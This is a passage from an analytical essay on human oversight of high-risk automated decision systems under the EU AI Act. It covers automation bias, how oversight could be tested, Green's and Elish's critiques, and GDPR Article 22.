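Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the "remain aware" requirement just by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without assessing it. They also see a risk in naming only one bias. A provider might comply by making reviewers suspicious of everything, which could raise *w* as well as *c* and harm the people whose correct decisions get overturned.

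Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. One bad decision is rarely enough, since the reviewer may have made a mistake for another reason, and repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including how long each decision took. A deployer with months of seeded-error results could give those experts much better evidence.

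These duties do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union moved them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the amending regulation, this was because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers without meeting these duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

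The standards matter because a company that follows an officially recognised one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. Its contents list has a clause called "Testing for automation bias" directly after one on awareness of that bias, so the drafters evidently want testing as well as a warning.

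### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. A small firm can complete it cheaply, without hiring a psychologist. But Baltimore County could have ticked a box for "staff can cancel an alert" without finding out that the principal might miss the cancellation.

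An experiment could test oversight by having reviewers monitor a system for a set time and counting the errors they catch and the interventions they get right. Running one requires expertise, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers are unclear. But a checklist can give clear answers even when the oversight does not work. It would be better to decide based on the possible harm. If a system can deny someone medical treatment, its oversight should be tested by experiment even when the checklist answers are clear.

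### Green's objection: oversight as permission

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for it. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results. Without that person, the agency might have had to fix the system or give it up.

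Much of the evidence on reviewers supports the first step, at least for the usual setup, where a person sees the machine's answer and accepts or rejects it. The 20-hour course on AI did not stop flawed advice from harming physicians' reasoning, so a duty to be aware of automation bias looks like a weak safeguard. But the first step does not hold for all oversight. People corrected most of the AI's errors in the bird experiment, and the Swedish screening trial cut radiologists' work without reducing detection.

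Lawmakers can also require more than a person's presence. The AI Act already requires authority and support for overseers, and a regulator could add a minimum time per case and measurement of *c* and *w*. Green similarly proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system.

These requirements meet his objection only if failing the test has consequences. If an agency measures a *c* of 20 per cent, files the report and carries on, the test gives people one more reason to trust a system that nobody effectively checks. The rule has to require, in advance, that an agency that fails the test redesign the review or stop using the system.

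### Elish's objection: the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This person takes the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Attributing the crash to pilot error leaves out how the automation had shaped the pilots' task and their practice at flying by hand.

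Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of AI can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control. At Kenwood, the alert's display may have hidden the cancellation from the principal, who could easily be blamed for missing it.

A test can protect reviewers as well as the public. Records that reviewers had 15 seconds per case, or that a third of their interventions had no effect, shift responsibility to whoever designed the job. An employer may therefore prefer not to keep such records, so a regulator would probably have to require them. Reviewers who know that every seeded error they miss counts against them may start overriding anything doubtful, which raises *w*. Using most of the results to improve the procedure would reduce that pressure.

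### When people are owed a human decision

Someone refused a loan may have a claim to a human decision even if a human reviewer is no more accurate than the machine. The reviewer can listen to an explanation, consider circumstances the form left out, and answer for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14's focus on overreliance may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy and accept occasional human error.

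Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and consent. Adding a nominal human reviewer does not necessarily exempt a decision from this rule. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that automated scoring can itself count as an automated decision if a lender's decision rests decisively on the score, even if an employee formally has the last word.

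An organisation that keeps a reviewer for this reason still has to test whether the reviewer can, and sometimes does, reach a different decision from the machine's. The reviewer's accuracy also matters, because each wrong override affects an applicant whom the machine had judged correctly.

Offering a human decision on request can reduce this conflict. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 950 right. If a person reviews them all, *c*/*w* has to exceed 19 for the results to improve. If 60 applicants appeal and 30 of them were wrongly refused, the ratio only has to exceed 1 for those 60 cases. But people who were wrongly given a loan will not appeal, and some who were wrongly refused will not know that they can or will not have the time.
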